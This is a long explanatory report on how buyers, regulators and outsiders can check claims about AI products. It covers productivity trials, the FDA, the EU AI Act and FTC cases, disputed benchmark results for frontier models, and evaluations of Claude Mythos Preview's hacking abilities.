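METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The survey covered both speed and value, because AI can help people quickly produce things that matter little, such as an interactive dashboard their project doesn't need. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of value. The researchers looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase. They could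 see public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general.

If people refuse to work without AI, a trial can give everyone a tool and compare the tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A buyer choosing between two products could copy this design. It would not show whether either product is better than working without AI, and the product that does better on one fixed task may not do better over a week of ordinary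 work.

### The Sergeant York gun and the Pentagon's test office

In the benefits office, the official who chose the software may also judge the trial. The US armed forces have had the same problem with weapons, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun is a well-documented example. Its two 40 mm guns, aimed by radar and a computer, were meant to protect Army troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft.

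The Army began the Sergeant York gun programme in February 1977 and planned to have the gun in service within six and a half years, partly by doing less testing before production. In 1981, it signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that included three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices. The options depended on calendar dates, not on how well the gun performed. According to *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the good prices put pressure on officials to keep buying despite the gun's technical problems.

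There were warnings about the gun. GAO testified that a check in November 1981 found old faults still uncorrected, and that a seven-month reliability test was cancelled because the prototypes were unfit for it. At a demonstration for important visitors, the gun swung towards the audience, and Defense Media Network reports that several people suffered minor injuries as they ran for cover.

In September 1983, Congress created an independent office for operational testing, in which ordinary troops try out a weapon in the field under realistic conditions. Development tests, by contrast, check the weapon against the contract's specifications under controlled conditions. The law forbids full production until the office's director has told the Secretary of Defense and Congress that the operational tests were adequate and showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat. The director reports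 to the Secretary, not to the service that wants to buy the weapon.

The Army had decided to produce the Sergeant York gun before the law passed. But in 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger withheld further production money until he saw more test results. In the development test, which finished in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications. Its first test in a realistic battlefield setting finished in June, when production was already in its fourth year. The Army concluded that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. The new test office called it only a marginal improvement, ineffective in its mission and too often out of service. Weinberger accepted the office's view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. By then, according to Time, the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 guns.

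The Army still wanted to finish a fleet of 263 guns. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quotes a retired general, Maloney, as saying that most of the money for the third production year was already gone and that completing it would bring a very high return. He was right to consider only the remaining cost, but the return depended on whether the guns worked, and the test had cast doubt on that.

The contract's unusually strong warranty could not have solved this, because it required Ford to fix the gun until it met the specifications in a development test but did not cover performance in the operational test. A buyer of AI software can make the same mistake by writing the vendor's accuracy score into the contract. The benefits office's exit clause instead refers to the minutes spent and errors made on the office's own claims.

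An earlier GAO review found that several major programmes besides the Sergeant York, including the B-1B bomber, had too little operational testing before production. It also found that summaries sent to Congress had omitted or misrepresented test results. A separate test office gives decision-makers a second account of the same test. The benefits office could get a similar safeguard by having its auditors, rather than the team that chose the software, analyse the trial and write the report.

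### Whether a trial is worth the delay

Vendors and impatient managers often object that a trial takes time. If the invented software saved the promised 15 minutes per claim, leaving half the caseworkers without it for 12 weeks would cost the benefits office about $74,000 in lost savings. Rechecking 1,200 decisions at half an hour each would add $24,000. But if the software saved only three minutes per claim, the office would lose $384,000 on a three-year contract with no exit clause. On these figures, the trial is worth running if the office thinks there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the software is that poor. A long trial would be hard to justify for a cheap subscription that the office can cancel any month.

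Skipping tests may also save less time than planned. When Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun, the Army expected it to be ready ten years after the programme began, instead of the planned six and a half. GAO found that a lack of test results was one cause of the delay, because without them the Army could not support its budget request and lost a year's purchase. Seven other major Army systems had taken an average of 12 years, so the faster approach might still have saved some time if the gun had worked. The realistic tests that Weinberger ordered cost $54 million, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), he said cancelling would save $3 billion.

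A stronger objection is that AI products may change before the results arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. A vendor may therefore be selling a newer version before a 12-week trial and a month of analysis are finished. METR's first coding result also became outdated quickly, since its second experiment, begun only months later, suggested the opposite.

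A more capable model does not always change the outcome the buyer measures. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about an accidental experiment. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5, and many developers had to go back to an older model for about two and a half weeks. The rate at which projects accepted their work barely changed, whereas first adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference. The period was short, and acceptance also depends on how quickly other people review the work, so the better model may have helped in ways this measure missed.

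A buyer can use a trial of an older version as a starting point if the report names the version and the dates. A product that failed is worth testing again if the vendor has fixed the cause, and the second trial should be cheaper because the office already has its baseline, pass mark and method of checking errors. If the product passes, the office can keep processing a random tenth of claims without it to check whether the benefit lasts after each update. METR's experience suggests that staff will increasingly resist working without it, so the office should agree on this with them before the software arrives.

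## What can regulators do about unsupported claims?

A field trial protects the office that runs it, but most buyers will never run one. Regulators can help those buyers by keeping a product off the market until the vendor supplies evidence, or by acting after a sale against a vendor whose claims lacked support. In the United States, medical products are the main kind of AI that regulators check before sale. The weapons scanners, licence-plate cameras and legal research tools described earlier needed no such approval.

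### How the FDA reviews medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it helps diagnose or treat disease. The evidence the agency asks for depends on the risk and on whether a similar product already exists.

Most AI medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The vendor has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. For software that detects fractures, the vendor would typically test it on stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and might also study whether doctors read X-rays better with its help. The vendor seldom has to run a trial on new patients. The comparison with an older product is a weak point, because a vendor can pass by matching a mediocre one.

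If no similar product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the vendor can make a De Novo request. It has to provide reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective, without relying on a comparison with another product. If the FDA agrees, it sets conditions for that type of product, and later vendors can compare their products with this one under 510(k). The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

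On all three routes, the vendor runs the studies or pays for them. FDA staff examine the methods and results and can ask for more data or inspect trial records. But the law does not require anyone outside the company to repeat the test, on the same cases or on new ones. FDA clearance therefore doesn't replace a hospital's own silent trial.

### Which software escapes review

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including electronic patient records, administrative tools and some software that helps doctors make decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains the four conditions that decision-support software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information,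 such as symptoms or a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's decision or recommend options. It must also let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA changed how it applies the condition about recommendations. Under its 2022 guidance, software failed this condition if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The new guidance keeps that interpretation, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

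The FDA's examples show how small a change can bring a product back under review.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA still oversees the software as a device |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
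| Drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

The invented fracture software analyses images, so it remains a device. But its vendor could probably sell, without FDA review, a separate program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and alerts staff also remains a device. Faruq and Deoras list it as one because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that people under time pressure are more likely to accept what a computer suggests.

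There is a good argument for the change. Under the 2022 guidance, a vendor could have avoided review by adding worse recommendations to a single sound one, which would not have made anybody safer. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the old guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said it added conditions without a clear basis in the statute and held back new tools.

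But when the FDA regulates less, doctors have to do more of the checking. In nonbinding guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, including the results of clinical studies. Doctors can use the vendor's description to question the software's recommendations, but with a patient waiting, they can't check whether the vendor tested the software on easy cases.

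In the same week, the FDA also eased its policy on wellness products that measure things such as blood pressure, and it made both changes without first seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review (2026). The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. These changes left the three review routes in place, so software that reads scans still has to go through one of them.

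### The EU's conformity assessment

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system will have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before a vendor can sell it. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

For nearly all of these uses, the vendor checks its own quality controls and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. An outside organisation known as a notified body must assess these unless the vendor has fully applied the relevant technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises. AI in medical devices goes through the assessment that EU device law already requires, which for most diagnostic software also involves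 a notified body.

Under the AI Act, a notified body examines the vendor's documents and can ask for more evidence. It must also carry out adequate tests itself, but only if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it. This requirement is closer to independent replication than anything in the FDA's routes. When a vendor assesses its own system, the Act requires no outside test before the sale. The Act also sets no minimum score, but a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must state in the instructions.

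These duties have not started. The amendment of July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the listed uses, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In the meantime, a European company buying software to sort job applicants has to do its own checking.

### Substantiation in US advertising law

Vendors of most other AI products in the United States face scrutiny only after they make their claims. The law that the FTC enforces bans deceptive business practices and requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a duty called substantiation.

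The FTC only has to prove that a vendor lacked adequate evidence when it made a claim, not that the product fails, which makes the agency's job easier. A vendor that advertises a guess of 95 percent has broken the rule even if the figure later proves correct. If an advertisement says that tests prove a claim, the vendor must have tests that prove it.

The amount of evidence a vendor needs depends on the product. The FTC considers, among other things, how much harm a false claim would do, what testing would cost and what experts in the field would expect. The vendor can run the tests itself, so this law does not require independent replication either.

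### Workado and the borrowed accuracy figure

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and for about a year charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and similar writing.

The company had not built the model or tested it on that kind of writing. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3 percent figure came from their tests on academic text. They also published results for other writing, where the model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text was 74.5 percent,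 and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI text.

The figures that undercut Workado's claim were already public, so the FTC did not need laboratory tests to make its case. But the agency described those figures loosely. Its announcement gives the product's accuracy on general content as 53 percent and quotes an official saying it "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2 percent is a sensitivity, the share of AI texts the tool correctly flagged, and doesn't measure how it treats human writing. If the mixture was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same test, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of human texts, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half.

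That is still far from 98.3 percent. Suppose an editor uses the tool on 100 articles, ten of them written by AI. It would correctly flag about five of the ten and wrongly flag about four of the 90 written by people, so people would have written nearly half of the flagged articles.

The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (FTC, 2025) sets out the terms. Workado may claim that its detectors work only if it already has reliable evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It has to keep that evidence, post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, and tell eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. It requires no payment, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

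### Pieces and one error in 100,000

The claim that Texas challenged in 2024 was much harder to check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which is the same limit.

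To support such a rate at 95 percent confidence, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. This assumes that the rate is per summary and uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on an error rate at three divided by the number of error-free trials. A clinician who spent three minutes checking each summary would need more than seven years of full-time work. Software could screen the summaries first, but the result would then depend on what the screening missed. With or without screening, the result would also depend on what the company counted as "severe".

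State attorneys general can bring such cases under their own consumer laws, and Texas used its ban on deceptive trade practices. Attorney General Ken Paxton concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The FTC was much more specific in its finding against Workado, where it named a test and a result.

Pieces agreed to disclose its accuracy metrics clearly and to ensure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on its products. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that Pieces paid nothing. The company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, it said that Paxton's announcement "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. The settlement did not resolve whether the error rate was accurate, which is what a hospital most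 needs to know.

### Nate and the staged purchases

The third case involves claims made to investors. Nate sold itself as a shopping app whose AI could complete a purchase on any retailer's website after one tap. In April 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below is the government's.

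According to the SEC's complaint (SEC, 2025), contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere filled in the orders by hand. Before one investor put money in, its employee tried the app, watched a purchase go through, and asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent for Nate's target users. In June 2021, a member of Nate's automation team told him the automation rate was "essentially zero".

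The SEC also describes how Nate staged its demonstrations. Saniger had engineers stand by to complete test purchases by hand, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly fill any later orders from those investors. An investor who tried the app again privately would therefore still have seen a staged result.

Nate's investors could have placed orders from an account with an unfamiliar name. This would have avoided the VIP list, though workers would still have handled the orders. Timing a few dozen of them might have revealed the manual work, because Saniger had told one investor that an order took ten seconds on average. Investors could also have insisted on seeing the company's records. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, and that Saniger restricted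 access to it and told people the data was a trade secret.

Nate raised more than $42 million and dissolved in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions. The court released Saniger on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's note from June, says that pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and that the court had set a conference for 5 November 2026. The SEC's case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. The SEC wants a court to fine him, take back his gains and bar him from running a public company.

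Quinn Emanuel describes the case against Saniger as the first over AI claims to investors that is heading for trial instead of a settlement. The government has to prove that his statements were false or misleading, whereas in an FTC advertising case it would be enough to show that he lacked evidence for them. The fraud charges also require proof of his state of mind.

### Rite Aid and the duty to test a purchase

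Regulators can also hold a buyer responsible. In December 2023, the FTC accused Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, of using face recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable safeguards. Rite Aid had bought the technology from outside vendors. The system compared shoppers' faces with photographs of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, and alerted staff when it found a match.

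The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused shoppers who had done nothing wrong. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it and did not track false matches afterwards. The company disputed the allegations but accepted an order barring it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

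This case was mainly about unfairness rather than false advertising. The FTC argued that Rite Aid had exposed shoppers to harm they could not avoid, when simple checks would have reduced it. A business that installs an untested product therefore can't assume that only the vendor will be held responsible. The case is less relevant to many of the buyers described earlier, because the FTC's powers generally do not cover public bodies or non-profit hospitals.

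### How enforcement changed in 2025 and 2026

The FTC kept bringing cases about exaggerated AI claims after the US administration changed in January 2025. According to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), it brought more than a dozen that year, and many involved claims made to other businesses. A vendor can't defend a false figure by saying that its customers are professionals. The FTC has also pursued companies that supplied others with deceptive sales material, so a vendor may be liable for the pitch its resellers use.

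The SEC set up a new unit in February 2025 whose work includes AI fraud. Misleading investors has generally brought companies and executives heavier penalties than misleading customers. Quinn Emanuel lists fines of $225,000 and $175,000 for two investment advisers that claimed AI abilities they lacked, and a prison sentence of a year and a day for the former head of Kubient, an advertising company that exaggerated what its fraud-detection AI had done. The truck maker Nikola, which released a film of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill, agreed to pay $125 million. By contrast, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, which helps explain why neither Workado nor Evolv paid a fine.

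The FTC did withdraw one order, against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one that could produce customer reviews. The FTC had acted in 2024 on the ground that users could post false reviews, but its only two sitting members set the order aside on 22 December 2025. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025) reports that they found that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first action under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to review all its past orders. The FTC could therefore set aside other orders too.

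The Rytr order was about what users might do with the product, not how well it worked. When the FTC withdrew the order, it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman at the time, had also led the agency when it approved the final order against Workado four months earlier. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (Hogan Lovells, 2025) predicts that the agency will demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. That would make cases against buyers harder to bring, though the Rite Aid complaint described plenty of harm.

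Industry also polices itself to some extent through the National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertisements but whose decisions have no legal force. Fleischaker says the division has repeatedly found demonstrations that imply a level of performance the AI cannot consistently deliver. The division has also objected to productivity claims that rest on users' impressions, and the figure of 26 minutes a day from the UK government's Copilot trial has the same weakness.

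### Too much enforcement, or too little and too late

The two FTC members who withdrew the Rytr order made the main argument for restraint. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Most writing tools can produce a false review, and a company that feared liability for every possible misuse might never release a writing tool.

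The argument is much weaker against requiring vendors to support their claims with evidence. Workado could keep selling its detector and only had to stop advertising a figure it could not support. A small vendor that can't afford a proper test may still respond by removing its figures and calling the product "trusted" or "powerful", which leaves buyers with nothing specific to question. But the FTC can already consider the cost of testing and demand less evidence where a mistake would do little harm.

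The opposite complaint is that enforcement comes too late. According to the FTC, Workado's website carried its accuracy claims until about June 2024. The order became final 14 months later. Nate had shut down more than two years before the government charged its founder. Rite Aid stopped using face recognition in 2020, three years before the FTC acted. An order can deter other vendors, but customers have usually paid by the time it is issued.

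Settlements also leave other vendors unsure how much evidence they need. Because the parties avoid a trial, no court rules on how large a test must be or how closely its cases must match those of customers. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about how the vendor trained and tested the model.

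Regulators could require vendors to publish, beside any accuracy figure, how many cases they used, where the cases came from, which version they tested and who ran the test. A single minimum accuracy would work poorly, because a rate that is fine for a tool that checks blog posts could be disastrous for one that summarises patients' records. Workado now has to post a description of its evidence. If every vendor had already been under that duty, Workado's customers could have learned from its website that the 98.3 percent figure came from tests on research abstracts.

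## How can claims about frontier models be checked?

Workado's customers could have found the test behind its accuracy figure, because the students who built the model had published their results. Frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are harder to check. Their developers make much broader claims, sometimes about models that nobody outside the company can use.

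The right check depends on the kind of claim. If a developer announces a mathematical proof, a computer may be able to check every step. If it announces a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, somebody has to rerun the test. And if it says a model can do useful work, outsiders need to set new tasks and grade the results themselves.

### Proofs that a computer can check

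On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1979. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the permanent is calculated by picking one number from each row without using any column twice, multiplying the numbers together, and adding up the products for every possible way of picking. For a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them, giving 4 − 6 = −2. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the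 table's size.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones, and anyone can download the files and run the check. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how many attempts failed beforehand or how much help the model had. By contrast, a vendor who shows only the best of ten X-ray reports hides important information about the other nine.

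People still have to read the definitions and the final statement. If a file defined a "small circuit" so narrowly that no circuit qualified, Lean would accept a meaningless theorem about small circuits. But these parts are usually a small share of the file, so reading them takes much less work than following the argument.

Lean also cannot show that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. ZURB recounts that the claim collapsed within days, after Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, looked into it. The model had found existing solutions in published papers. ZURB contrasts this with the results OpenAI released in August 2026. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes these as ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof.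 The contrast is only partly right, because Lean would also have accepted a correct proof copied from an old paper.

A customer cannot tell from the VP ≠ VNP proofs how often the models succeed on such problems, or at what cost. Anthropic could have published the same files whether its model had solved one problem out of two or one out of 200. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in Chinese, states that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Two separate successes make luck a less likely explanation, but both companies chose which result to announce.

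OpenAI disclosed more about the cost of an earlier result. In September 2026, it announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The Next Web adds that roughly 10,000 agents took about 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if they all ran throughout. These figures do not give a success rate, because OpenAI had tried the model on several famous open problems and quoted the cost of the one it solved.

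When OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes result on a press call, it had not yet published the proof, so outsiders had nothing to check. Two mathematicians working on closely related problems, one at New York University and one at Anthropic, had already posted papers with Lean files. OpenAI took another approach with the Yang–Mills problem in quantum physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Physicists are the right people to judge whether the definitions describe the intended theory, but it would have been better if someone other than OpenAI had chosen them.

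### Benchmark scores and the model on sale

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, could solve over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that had created FrontierMath, tested the released version and found that it solved about 10 percent of the problems.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Epoch AI used 290 problems and OpenAI's figure came from a set of 180, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 7 to 14 percent and 19 to 32 percent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing time, and that the different problems might also have affected the score. The model had also changed before release. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark and had tested the December version, said that OpenAI had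 tuned the released version for chat and product use. OpenAI's figure was probably genuine, but customers did not get the version and settings that produced it.

OpenAI had also funded the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers, which Epoch AI did not make clear at first. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and kept some problems back so that it could check.

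Meta was more open about promoting a different version of its model from the one it released, though it disclosed this only in the small print. Visitors to the leaderboard LMArena ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. LMArena converts the votes into chess-style ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the time. In April 2025, Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. A note said the rated version was experimental and optimised for conversation. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules. A version check like the one described earlier would have exposed either gap, but only after the model's release.

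OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9 percent on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. But scores also depend on the test conditions. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, OpenAI ran the puzzles with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and compared the result with those of older models tested without it. MindStudio fairly points out that the adapter may reflect how OpenAI's products work. But somebody would have to run the older models with the same adapter to find out how much of the improvement came from the model.

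Reproducing a score is of little use if the benchmark is faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report eight benchmark reviews by Epoch AI. One passed, three were flawed, and the other four had too little public information for a verdict.

New problems avoid the risk that a model has already seen the answers. First Proof, a test of research mathematics, also dealt with the version problem by admitting only publicly available models. That rule excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the unreleased version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Nature. OpenAI was the only big company to take part, and three academic groups supplied the other systems. The rule suits buyers, who need to know about the products they can get, but it leaves developers' claims about unreleased models untested.

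### High scores and consistent results

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts, and a model can have a high average without being dependable. In Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, described earlier, the five best models' scores fell by more than ten points, to about 86 percent, when the models had to be right on every attempt.

The Google researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86 percent probably understates how consistent models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text. A buyer who wants a model to read scanned forms therefore has more reason to worry than one who wants it to edit letters.

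Another widely quoted measure uses a low standard of reliability. METR, the evaluator that ran the coding trials described earlier, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. This is rapid progress, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so a manager should not assume it can take over a 27-hour job.

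### The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

An occasional success matters much more when the ability is dangerous, because a hacker who succeeds on one attempt in ten still gets in.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. This restriction also made the claim hard to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that it was unclear under what conditions it had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

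The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But according to Quinn, AISI's researchers could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Those three successes show that it can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

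In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on exploiting flaws separately from the evidence on finding them. For exploiting, it merged about fifteen benchmarks into one index, adapting the method of Epoch's general index. That method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is about 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 1, a model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2 percent and one six units above scores 99.8 percent. Models with very different abilities can therefore get nearly equal scores on a benchmark that is too easy, as happened with several of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

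On the merged index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but newer and harder benchmarks also showed big gaps between the two models. Some sceptics had concluded otherwise because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. This confusion between versions made Mythos Preview look worse, whereas similar confusion over o3 and Llama 4 had made their developers look better.

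The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they spent more on looking. A fair test would give the old and new models the same code and budget.

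The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got much less from Mythos Preview. It reported one minor flaw and four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. That is plausible, but those tools had searched curl first, and the developers had presumably fixed what they found, leaving fewer flaws for Mythos Preview to find. Nobody knows how many flaws curl still had, so the model could have found nearly all of them or missed many. Planting known flaws in a copy of the program would better measure how many the model misses, just as hiding test weapons does for a scanner.

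Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them probably lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. That seems right on this evidence. Since then, outsiders have been able to test similar abilities. By October, GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. In a controlled test reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

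### Can a model invent a training method?

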